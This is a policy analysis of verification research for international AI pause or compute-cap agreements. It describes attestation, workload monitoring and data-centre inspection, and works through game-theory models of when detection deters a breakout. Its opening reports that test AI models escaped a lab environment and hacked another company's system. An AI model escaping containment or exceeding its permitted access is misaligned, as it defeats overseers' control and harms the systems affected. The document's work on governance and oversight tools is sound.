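# Verification research for AI agreements as a hedge across different kinds of AI race

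## What verification research is and what it would mean for it to be a hedge

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems themselves carry out. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company's internal system (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN).

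The signatories reasoned that society may at some point need to buy time, that no company or country will slow down alone, and that the means to slow down together do not yet exist. They did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, a signatory quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that "maybe we never need to use" the capacity he wanted built, but he still called the work urgent.

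It is less clear which tools they had in mind. Fortune (2026) found the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that answered the letter with 23 policy proposals, thought the wording could cover many different measures. Six of the proposals concern verification, which means checking that a party keeps an agreed limit, using methods that party cannot easily falsify. Verification research develops and tests the tools for such checks.

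### What a limit would be, and why a rival would want proof

The simplest limit is a cap on training compute. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses the example of a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, which the signatory states raise in steps as agreed conditions are met. Finke notes that such a cap would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

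A pause goes further. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models one in which two countries stop research on stronger capabilities but continue safety research. Its reference point is Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China declare their compute, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and confine training runs to audited sites. Other rules are milder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of requiring a powerful model to pass specified tests before its developer deploys it widely. IFP would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encourage companies that cross one to move chips and staff into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely.

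Much of the checking is the same whichever rule governments pick. Verifiers have to establish which models, data and code ran on a country's declared chips, and confirm that there are no large undeclared stocks of chips elsewhere. Whether the rule itself makes anyone safer is a separate question, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, and verification tools cannot answer it.

A government that holds back its own companies wants proof that its rival is doing the same, because the rival could otherwise use the time to pull ahead, and because restraint at home does little for safety if the rival's careless system causes the disaster. Gan uses the concepts of a breakout, a secret advance by one party while the other keeps to the agreement, and a response window, the time the complying side has to respond before the breakout becomes decisive. Evidence of a breakout has to arrive within that window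 to be useful. Verification is easier within one country, because a government can threaten its companies with legal action, and IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology.

### The tools

In attestation, a processor with suitable security features issues a signed statement about what it is, where it is or what it is running, and an outsider can check the signature. Nvidia already sells chips with some of the groundwork in their "Confidential Computing" features, and IFP wants more robust versions. Baker and colleagues judge that security features inside the chip offer the fullest view of how an AI chip is being used. But these features require the verifying side to trust hardware that its rival may have supplied, and owners may have to replace older chips that lack adequate protection.

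Workload monitoring measures activity around a chip without modifying the chip itself. Training a model and answering customers' questions may differ in power draw and in the traffic between chips, so instruments on the power supply or network cables can help to tell them apart. The verifying side can also re-run a small sample of the declared work and check whether the results match. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests that such tools might support, for example, the claim that a given set of chips only runs finished models and does no training. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds this equipment, so it has a commercial interest in verification. Engineers could fit some of these instruments to chips already in use.

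Data centre inspection is the oldest of the three ideas and depends least on new technology. Outsiders enter the building, count the chips, and examine the equipment and records. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that more physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. The drawback is that an inspector who can confirm what a building does may also learn things its owner wants to keep secret.

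None of these tools will find an undeclared data centre. For that, states rely on national technical means, the monitoring a country can do alone, such as satellite imagery and intelligence collection. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need little new technology. Most of the newer technical tools are not yet working prototypes, and IFP reports that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

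### Research, installation and agreement

Much of the disagreement over the letter came from treating preparation and restraint as the same thing. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, complained that many opponents began by ignoring the difference between preparing for a later intervention and calling for it now. In the case of verification, there are three steps to distinguish.

Verification research happens on a bench or in a small test cluster. Amodo is testing a re-computation system on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools and publishes its findings, including failures. IFP estimates that an ideal prototyping cluster would cost tens of millions of dollars.

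Installation means fitting the tools to data centres that companies and governments use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes one scheme for checking AI work in data centres. It calls for purpose-built verification hardware in the facilities, plus a separate data centre that both sides trust to run confidential checks. Harack and colleagues think this kind of verification could be possible within a few years, given serious effort.

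An agreement is a political decision, which governments can make with or without good verification tools. IFP expects that governments wanting a reliable deal today would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres. Companies could also install verification tools without a treaty, for instance to prove to one another that they keep dangerous virology data out of their training sets. And the research can fail, or succeed and go unused.

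The distinction between researching verification and installing it matters when counting harms. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power, and they are wary of verification tools that can also be used for enforcement. Most of these dangers arise once the tools are installed. A laboratory prototype poses much less danger, though its design flaws can be carried into a later standard.

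### Three kinds of race

The value of proof to a government depends on what the government would do with it. That in turn depends on the race structure, the pattern of payoffs that determines whether each rival gains from stopping, cheating or finishing first. A small table can show this pattern for two countries, A and B, that each choose to pause or advance. The left number in each cell is A's payoff and the right number is B's, in arbitrary units where higher is better.

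Gan supplies numbers for an arms race, in which each side prefers joint restraint to joint racing yet gains most by advancing while the other holds back:

| Arms race | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan values a country's survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A joint pause leaves each country with half the control, for a payoff of 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A successful breakout has a payoff of 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. These numbers are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control.

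A does better by advancing whatever B does. It gets 3.2 rather than 2.5 if B pauses, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if B advances. The same is true for B, so both advance and get 1.0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used for the AI companies' position in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Knowing that B has paused doesn't deter A from advancing, but the likelihood that B will detect a breakout in time and resume advancing can, because that would cut A's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0.

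Now change one assumption. Suppose that a country racing alone runs the same 40 percent risk of catastrophe as two countries racing each other. Gan's formula then yields a coordination race:

| Coordination race | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| A advances | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If A is confident that B has paused, A prefers to pause too, because its payoff is 2.5 from pausing and 2.2 from advancing. If A fears that B is advancing, A will advance, because its payoff is then 1.0 from advancing and 0.4 from pausing. Doubt about B is enough to make A race, so good evidence that B has paused might be enough to stop the race without any threat. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) describe a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma of this kind. They argue that a race makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage,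 but a technology that powerful is also the kind most likely to provoke a war or escape its makers' control.

In a winner-take-all race the first to reach a decisive capability gets nearly all the value and the runner-up gets little. Going back to Gan's original risks and raising the value of control from 4 to 10 gives:

| Winner-take-all race | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 5.2, 5.2 | 0.6, 8.0 |
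| A advances | 8.0, 0.6 | 2.8, 2.8 |

The ranking of the four outcomes is the same as in the arms race, but the stakes of coming second are far larger. The 2.8 in the bottom right cell is the average of 5.8 for the side that wins the open race and −0.2 for the side that loses it, assuming each is equally likely to win. A leader may put its chances above 90 percent. If it also believes that a pause would let the rival draw level, it expects more from an open race than the 5.2 it would get from a perfectly verified pause, so no verification tool will persuade it to pause.

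That last case, in which the players would rather race together than hold back together, is called Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs of this type in each round, giving each player 2 if both developed unsafely and 1 if both developed safely. Over the whole race, joint safety gave higher payoffs than joint unsafe development only when the maximum risk of ruin from unsafe play exceeded about 13 percent. So a player's estimate of the danger can determine which game it thinks it is in.

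Real rivalries need not fit any of the three tables exactly. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the winner's advantage vary from 0 to 1 and find that a smaller advantage can make a joint pause stable. They also describe a case where both states fear catastrophe so much that each would pause anyway, so verification adds little, and another where the leader pauses while the laggard races. Two governments might also disagree about which case they are in.

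### What "hedge" could mean

A hedge is an investment that limits losses in unfavourable futures at a small cost in the others. People who call verification research a hedge may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The boldest claim is that verification research helps in every race structure. Supporting it would require evidence, from models or history, that better tools improve the outcome in coordination races, arms races and winner-take-all races alike, or that the tools are useful without any agreement. The claim is hardest to support when there is a confident leader, because that leader does not want a deal. It then has to rest on other uses of the tools, such as checking how buyers use exported chips instead of banning sales to whole countries, as Baker and colleagues suggest. A single plausible race structure in which the tools have no benefit would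 defeat the claim.

A more modest claim is that little is lost by doing the research in futures where it does not help. IFP applies a similar test to all its proposals, asking for low costs or clear benefits even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. The relevant measure is regret, the gap between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded. Small budgets and harmless prototypes would support the claim. It would be weaker if the work drew scarce engineers away from computer security, or if a government trusted a tool that its rival had learned to fool and slowed down as a result.

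The sceptical view is that the research is useful only if a treaty becomes reachable. Low demand for the tools outside a treaty would support this view, as would tools that fit only one set of treaty terms. Amodo concedes that some of its tools are general and others apply to only one claim, and that its engineers need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most.

Even if sceptics are right that an agreement is unlikely, it doesn't follow that governments should wait to fund verification research. If the tools take years to build and a political opening lasts for months, funding them beforehand has option value, meaning that being able to act later is worth something even if nobody ever does. The research may also make a treaty more likely. Harack and colleagues argue that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it, and that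 work done now can reduce the costs and security worries that would otherwise deter them. If they are right, an agreement is unlikely today partly because there has been so little verification research.

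## Game models in which each side gains by cheating

In an arms race, a government may hold back from a breakout if it thinks its rival would detect it in time to respond. Gan calculates how likely timely detection must be to deter a breakout, the most that monitoring can cost, and how long two countries would keep paying for it. From these results, one can calculate what a cheaper monitoring tool would be worth.

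### A one-in-three chance of detection

The game has a leader and a follower, six months apart in AI capability, and a proposed 36-month pause. At a public review date, the leader proposes how intensively to monitor, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring up front, and each then either pauses or secretly advances. Monitoring may turn up evidence of a secret advance before the response window closes. The country that paused then decides whether to restart its own programme or keep waiting.

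The payoffs come from the arms race table in the previous section and are labelled here as C = 2.5 for mutual restraint, T = 3.2 for an unanswered breakout, R = 1.0 for a contested race and S = 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. A country that finds evidence of a breakout does better by restarting (1.0) than by waiting (0.6), so its rival should expect it to restart.

A country that complies gets a certain 2.5. If it cheats and the rival finds out in time, the two are back in a contested race and the cheater gets 1.0, a loss of 1.5. If the rival doesn't, the cheater gets 3.2, a gain of 0.7. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of timely detection is below 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent.

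A breakout at that level of monitoring would still succeed 68 percent of the time. In this model, monitoring deters cheating by making it not worth the risk. It does much less to stop a government that cheats anyway, whether through miscalculation or because it values control more than the model assumes.

To turn the 32 percent into an amount of monitoring, Gan assumes that evidence of a breakout turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. Over a response window of w months, the chance of at least one finding is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence then requires

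m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)].

ξ measures the temptation to cheat, which rises with the payoff from an unanswered breakout and falls as cooperation becomes more rewarding. With the payoffs above, ξ is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or about 0.383. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, so w is 12 and m must be at least 0.032. This is a light regime, with one finding every 31 months on average.

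The second condition concerns what the countries will pay. Each bears a cost of η for every unit of m, and it accepts the agreement only if cooperation, less the monitoring bill, still beats the contested race:

m ≤ (C − R) / η.

Gan sets η at 27, which caps m at 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. The cap is above the 0.032 that deterrence needs, so both countries can rationally accept the agreement and keep to it. He calls such an agreement "supportable". The cost η is in the same arbitrary units as the payoffs, and he doesn't convert it into dollars or inspectors.

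The room between the two conditions is narrow, and monitoring that is enough to deter a rival may fall well short of what a cautious defence ministry would accept. Suppose a government insists on an even chance of catching a breakout. The same formulas then give a monitoring cost of 1.56 (the arithmetic here is not in the paper), just above the 1.5 that cooperation is worth. A 90 percent chance of detection takes six times as much monitoring as deterrence does, and would be worth its cost to the countries only if η fell below about 8.

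### Why the window shrinks

During the pause the countries keep installing chips, which they use to serve customers and do safety research. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every twelve months because extra compute has diminishing returns.

A secret programme launched in month 24 therefore starts from the same capability as one launched on the first day, but with 16 times the compute and four times the research capacity. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months one year in, and 5.7 months two years in. A government that watched only the gap between the two countries' best models would see no change, because both models are frozen.

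Deterring a breakout still requires a 32 percent chance of detection, but the monitors now have less than half the time to achieve it. The required rate of findings rises from 0.032 a month to 0.067, and the monitoring burden at η = 27 rises to 1.8. Both countries would rather race than accept that burden. Their preference switches to racing when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, in month 18.9 of the pause.

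If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation could be sustained only to month 10.9. This suggests that a pause would last longer if it also slowed chip purchases. Gan mentions other remedies, such as an earlier scheduled restart or a detection standard that tightens as the pause goes on. A tightening standard needs monitoring that can improve during the agreement, so research would have to continue after the signing.

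### What cheaper monitoring buys

If verification research succeeds, it lowers η. Gan calculates the result for his baseline cost, double that cost and half of it. The last column of the table is simple arithmetic from his payoffs.

| Monitoring cost (η) | Shortest workable window (months) | Last month in which cooperation is supportable | Each country's gain over racing at the start, after paying for monitoring |
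|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 13.8 | never | none, both race |
| 27 | 6.9 | 18.9 | 0.64 |
| 13.5 | 3.4 | 31.8 | 1.07 |

When the cost η is 54, the countries never start cooperating. They start only when η is below about 47, the point at which the cheapest effective monitoring uses up the whole gain from cooperating. A research programme that cut the cost from 90 to 54, a 40 percent reduction, would not make an agreement possible, but a further cut of about 13 percent would.

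Below the threshold, lowering η makes cooperation last longer. Gan's catch-up times imply that η has to be under about 40 for cooperation to last six months, under 34 for a year, 28 for eighteen months and 22 for two years. Once η is below about 16, lowering it further again adds no time, because a 36-month pause would reach its scheduled end before a late breakout could succeed. Cheaper monitoring would still save money.

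At the threshold of η = 47, the two governments are indifferent between the agreement and the race, and their net gain grows from zero as the cost falls further. Everyone else benefits immediately, because in the game the chance of catastrophe drops from 40 percent to 10 percent when the agreement starts, and third countries pay nothing for the monitoring. So outsiders, including philanthropic funders and smaller states, may have reason to finance research that neither rival would fund for its own benefit.

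This doesn't establish how high real monitoring costs are. If they are far above the threshold, years of sound engineering could fail to make any agreement easier to reach, but if they are already below it, even modest improvements would help. Early laboratory progress is a poor guide to which is true.

Research and preparation could shorten a country's response time as well as lower the cost of monitoring. The figures so far assume that a country can restart its programme as soon as it learns of a breakout. If restarting takes one month, the last supportable date at η = 27 falls from month 18.9 to 14.8, and if it takes two months, to 10.9. A government that had paid for excellent monitoring but had no plan for acting on a finding would lose much of the benefit. Cheaper monitoring can make up for a slow response, since at half the baseline cost, cooperation lasts to month 25.4 even with a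 two-month delay.

Gan also considers an agreement in which the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, in addition to the pause, and both sides verify that it happens. In his simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause that both sides keep by about a third, from 2.3 percent to 1.6 percent. He applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk assumed in the game, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and moves the last supportable date from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The benefit remains as long as the extra checking raises η by no more than 27 percent. This supports research into verifying a laboratory's safety work, which is a different technical problem from verifying that it has stopped training larger models.

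### Rivals that are nearly equal

The follower in the main example gets about 81 percent of its early progress from diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. Its own research runs only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. As the follower closes the gap, it has less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

A stronger follower doesn't slow down in this way. With as much compute as the leader and the same six-month lag, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at η = 27 no agreement can start. By the same test as before, η would have to be below about 17 for one to start. At η = 13.5 an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula for this case it would end only about five months later. A two-year pause between these two countries would require η below 5, less than a fifth of the baseline.

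When the two countries are also equal in capability, a country that cheats by advancing secretly takes the lead at once. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Gan therefore considers how long a lead must be to decide the contest. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, cooperation is never supportable at η = 27. If it takes twelve months, cooperation is supportable until month 12.4, and if it takes eighteen, until month 22.8. Roussel and colleagues, whose model doesn't include monitoring, also find that the temptation to race is strongest when the rivals are nearly equal.

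For a clear leader and a distant follower, cheaper monitoring mostly prolongs an agreement they could have reached anyway. For near equals, it can determine whether they reach one at all, but the cost has to fall much further. Anyone citing the 18.9-month figure for or against verification research should first specify which kind of rivalry they mean.

### A prize ten times larger

The winner-take-all table in the previous section raised the value of control from Gan's 4 to 10, and many people who expect such a race would set it far higher. The figures below, which are not in his paper, apply his two conditions with the value of control set at 40 in his payoff formulas. Everything else is unchanged, including the 12-month window for both sides. The third column of numbers is for a weaker country with a 20 percent chance of winning a contested race against a rival with an 80 percent chance.

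| | Control worth 4, even chances | Control worth 40, even chances | Control worth 40, weaker side of an 80–20 race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (C) | 2.5 | 18.7 | 7.9 |
| Unanswered breakout (T) | 3.2 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Contested race (R) | 1.0 | 11.8 | 4.6 |
| Waiting while the rival advances (S) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of detection needed to deter | 32% | 66% | 88% |
| Highest η at which an agreement can start | 47 | 77 | 18.7 |

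With even chances, the larger prize makes cheating more tempting, and deterrence now needs a 66 percent chance of detection. But the gain from cooperating has also grown, from 1.5 to 6.9, because a joint pause makes a catastrophe less likely, and a catastrophe would destroy the prize along with everything else. The countries can therefore do much more monitoring and still gain from cooperating. At η = 27, monitoring uses up about 2.4 of the 6.9, and cooperation remains supportable. The chance of detection needed never exceeds 70 percent, however high the value of control, as long as the catastrophe risks stay as Gan set them.

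Agreement is harder to reach in the lopsided race because a pause preserves each side's share of control. The weaker country keeps only a fifth by cooperating, while a successful breakout would give it full control. It will comply only if the chance of detection is at least about 88 percent. At η = 27, that much monitoring lowers its payoff by 4.8, but cooperation is worth only 3.3 more to it than racing. It will agree only if η falls to about 18.7, a cut of roughly 30 percent.

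The stronger country could also overcome this obstacle by paying both countries' monitoring costs. These total about 9.5, and it gains 10.5 from cooperating, so it would still come out slightly ahead. Gan's game does not let one country pay the other's share, but real negotiators could agree to this, and it would have the same effect as a research breakthrough.

If the pause instead let the weaker country catch up, the stronger one would be like the confident leader described in the previous section, and no verification tool would persuade it to pause. With these payoffs, an 80 percent chance of winning is already enough to make it prefer racing, because it would expect 19.0 from racing and 18.7 from the pause.

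On these numbers, winner-take-all stakes do not by themselves rule out a verified agreement. Unequal chances are a bigger obstacle, because they leave one side with little to lose. All the values are illustrative, and the calculation keeps η fixed while the prize grows tenfold. A country with ten times as much to win would probably spend more on hiding its programme, which would make monitoring more expensive in the cases where the table makes it look affordable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) adds that verification may stabilise a race during development and destabilise it near the finish, unless the rivals also agree to share the prize.

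### How much a cheat gains by moving first

Besides setting the amount of monitoring, an agreement's terms determine each country's position when it learns that the other has cheated. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the most stable agreement is the one under which cheating least improves a country's chance of winning the race.

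Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a proposed technology in which a dedicated processor alongside an AI chip produces checkable claims about what the chip has done or will do. Aarne and Petrie compare two agreements that could use it. In the first, the chips only produce reports, and governments check them and retaliate if someone breaks the rules. In the second, the chips enforce the rules themselves, for example by blocking the training of any model above a certain size unless it passes safety checks, and no country can change those rules alone.

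Under an agreement enforced by chip restrictions, a country that secretly disables the restrictions on its own chips gains a large head start, because its rival's chips are still locked. Under an agreement based on reports alone, the rival can respond as soon as it detects the breach. Chip restrictions sound safer because a country can't simply walk away from them, but when both countries can leave more easily, each gains less by leaving first.

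They support the argument with a small model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each country, and losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Let V be the value of winning, d the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the country that defects first goes on to win. Neither side gains by defecting if

V × (1 − d) × q < 1.

With V = 1.5 and d = 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as q is below 0.74, so a first mover would need odds of about three to one to make cheating worthwhile. If detection were instant, q would stay near one half. Aarne and Petrie think their proposed system could detect a breach fast enough to keep q well under the limit.

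The result is sensitive to V. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit on q drops to about 0.56, and even a small head start makes cheating worthwhile. A higher risk of catastrophe raises the limit, which returns to 0.75 at d = 33 percent. Above a certain value of d, no head start makes cheating worthwhile. The text gives this threshold as 1/V, but the inequality gives 1 − 1/V, which is one third when V is 1.5.

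A country that is already ahead has less reason to join. With an 80 percent chance of winning, it would accept the agreement at V = 1.5 only if it put the danger of a race above about 17 percent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to make joining more attractive. In the 80–20 example above, the weaker side needed the incentive instead, because the pause let the leader keep its share of control, whereas in Aarne and Petrie's model the agreement cancels the lead.

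In both models, cheating can be deterred without reliable detection. In Gan's baseline, a side is deterred even though it would get away with cheating about two times in three. In Aarne and Petrie's model, an agreement can hold even if the first mover would win almost three times in four. *The Manhattan Trap* goes further and argues that in a race based on mistrust, verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation.

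The argument about head starts matters for choosing which tools to develop. A monitor that detects a breach within days keeps q close to one half even if the evidence is incomplete. A lock built into the chip is valuable only while nobody can pick it, and the more completely rivals rely on it, the more a secret flaw helps whoever knows about it. Research on locks therefore carries a risk that research on monitors mostly avoids. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a reporting-only agreement has a different weakness. Each country still holds large stocks of unrestricted chips, and if the agreement collapsed, both could immediately use them for the methods it had banned. Aarne and Petrie expect this danger to discourage defection, though it would make any collapse worse.

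They also describe a case in which the ranking reverses. If a cheater could do something decisive within hours of breaking the rules, a rival would have no time to respond even if it detected the cheating immediately, and only enforcement by the chips would help. In 2025 they did not think this plausible.

### Assumptions that carry the results

Gan's conclusions change considerably with the assumed payoffs. In his game, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent in a race and 10 percent in a joint pause, but in his simulation of the same scenario the figures are 80 percent and 2.3 percent. With the simulation's figures, a country that catches the other cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race so likely to end in disaster, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research during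 the pause, when a race is survivable enough. At the baseline cost, cooperation can then be sustained until month 10.4.

When the simulation puts the risk of racing much lower, at 28 percent, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but the pause is worth less to both countries. At η = 27, cooperation ends almost immediately, in month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 5.3, a gain of about five months, compared with about thirteen in the main example. The benefit of cheaper monitoring therefore depends heavily on how dangerous governments believe a race to be, which the model cannot determine.

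Another assumption is that a breakout is decisive when the follower overtakes the paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months. But after restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only that final milestone counts, the follower's breakout fails and the leader needs much less monitoring to feel safe. The shrinking window matters only if a temporary lead is useful, for instance because a country could exploit it before either side reaches the milestone.

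In the game, every monitoring finding is true and public. Real instruments produce false alarms, which could send two honest countries back into the race. Real evidence may also come from an intelligence source that a government does not want to reveal, which makes it harder to convince others. A cheating country in the model also cannot lower its chance of detection. Lowering running costs is therefore not enough as a research goal. A cheap tool that is easy to fool or often raises false alarms would not deliver the benefits in the table.

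Even with adequate monitoring, the two conditions show only that cooperation is possible. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. Other omissions from the model could favour an agreement. The game covers a single review, and Gan notes that repeated renewals might make cooperation easier because each country would have future agreements to lose.

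Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring. His game leaves out the security risk of transparency, meaning what a rival could learn from inspecting a data centre. A monitoring system that was cheap to run but exposed a country's most valuable secrets would easily pass Gan's test, but the country might still refuse to accept it.

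## Game models of trust, speed of news and winner-take-all racing

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If both men meant what they said, their companies are in a coordination race.

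This suggests an objection to verification research. Partners who both want to stop gain nothing by cheating, so they shouldn't need verification. *The Manhattan Trap* partly accepts this, saying that if two governments each knew the other was rational, both would see that neither had a reason to cheat, and verification might play only a partial role in their trust.

Two sides that would both rather stop than race may still race if they doubt each other. Suppose A and B get 3 each if they stop together and 1 each if they race together. A side that stops alone gets 0, and a side that races alone gets 2. Let p be A's confidence that B will stop. A's expected payoff is 3p from stopping and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing, so A stops only if p is at least 1/2. If each side puts the chance that the other will stop at 40 percent, both race, even though neither would gain by racing if the other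 stopped.

Now give A an instrument that catches a racing rival with probability q, early enough for A to start again and get 1 instead of 0. Stopping is then worth 3p + q(1 − p), and A stops if

p ≥ (1 − q) / (2 − q).

If B has the same instrument, B would also sometimes catch A racing, which lowers the confidence needed further, to (1 − q)/2.

| Chance of catching a racing rival (q) | Confidence A needs if only A can monitor | Confidence A needs if both can monitor |
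|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.8 | 1/6 | 1/10 |

In Gan's arms race model, monitoring achieves nothing until the chance of detection is high enough to deter cheating. The model here has no such minimum, because each improvement in monitoring lowers the confidence A needs in order to stop. An improvement changes A's decision, however, only if A's confidence was just short of the threshold. A side that is 60 percent confident will stop without monitoring, while one that is 20 percent confident needs q to be at least 0.75 if it alone can monitor.

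False alarms can cancel the benefit. Suppose A's instrument wrongly flags an honest partner as cheating with probability f, and a false alarm sends both sides back to racing. The confidence needed becomes (1 − q)/(2 − 2f − q), and the instrument helps only if q is more than twice f. For example, an instrument that catches half of all cheats but wrongly flags a quarter of honest partners provides no benefit.

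### How fast the news has to travel

The example assumes that news of a cheat arrives in time or not at all. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets the length of the delay vary. In its model, two companies develop a technology, and each company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Every advance of the frontier risks a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. A company that stops developing cannot restart. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

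Early on, the risk is small and each company prefers to continue regardless of what its rival does. Later, the risk outweighs the extra profit, and from that point a company would rather stop, as long as its rival stops soon afterwards. If each company sees the other's decision immediately, neither goes past that point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see it and then want to stop as well.

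A delay changes this. The company that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the risk of disaster continues because the rival is still advancing. In the model, news of a stop arrives at random at an average rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. If the news is too slow, both companies may race until disaster strikes, because neither gains by stopping alone. In the simplest version this can happen when

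ω < rα / (λ − α + β).

Here α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, λ the hazard of disaster while the race continues, and r the rate at which companies discount the future.

With the paper's illustrative values (r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1), the threshold is 1/15. A hazard of λ = 1 means that a race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average, so news of a stop would have to take about 15 times as long as the disaster before endless racing could sustain itself. This requirement on the speed of news is very lenient because a joint stop is worth 10 to each company and an endless race about 1.2. A more dangerous technology makes the requirement easier to meet, while impatience and larger gains from progress make it harder.

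Above the threshold, both companies eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second, because the company that continues until it sees the other stop gains a small lead. Both therefore wait, and go past the point where they should have stopped. The lead from waiting is limited to what a company can build before news of the other's stop arrives, so faster news makes waiting less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most of the order of 1/ω.

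In the example, the proof applies once ω exceeds about 18. At ω = 100, the formula limits the expected overshoot to 0.18 units of time, and so the chance of disaster to about 16 percent. At ω = 200, the limits are 0.08 units and about 8 percent. Faster detection therefore continues to reduce the danger well beyond the speed needed to rule out an endless race.

### A rival that may never stop

So far, each company has known that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Trust is the probability each company assigns to its rival being rational.

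Under this kind of doubt, the companies can agree to stop on the same date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news helps a company that stops first, because a rational rival will notice sooner and the first company will spend less time exposed.

Faster news can do harm when companies agree to stop on a set date. Suppose A and B have both promised to stop on Monday. A could carry on until it sees that B has stopped. That way A doesn't fall behind if B never stops, and if B does stop, A has only run some extra risk while waiting for the news. Faster news shortens the wait and so reduces that risk, which makes waiting more attractive. But if both companies wait for proof, neither stops.

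With the same illustrative values and an average delay of two time units, the outcome depends on trust as follows. The percentages are the paper's odds converted into probabilities.

| Trust that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Both may stop at once on an agreed date, or both may race until disaster; neither will go first |
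| Above about 17% | Going first can pay, and two rational companies rarely race forever |

In the last row, the chance that two rational companies race forever is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. If each company thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as not, this upper limit is about 4 percent.

When trust is about 8 percent and news takes three units of time on average to arrive, the companies can still stop together on an agreed date. Once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, companies lose so little by waiting for proof that the agreed stop collapses, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units. A research programme that cut the delay from three units to one would therefore make disaster certain, and a further cut to half a unit would make a stop possible again.

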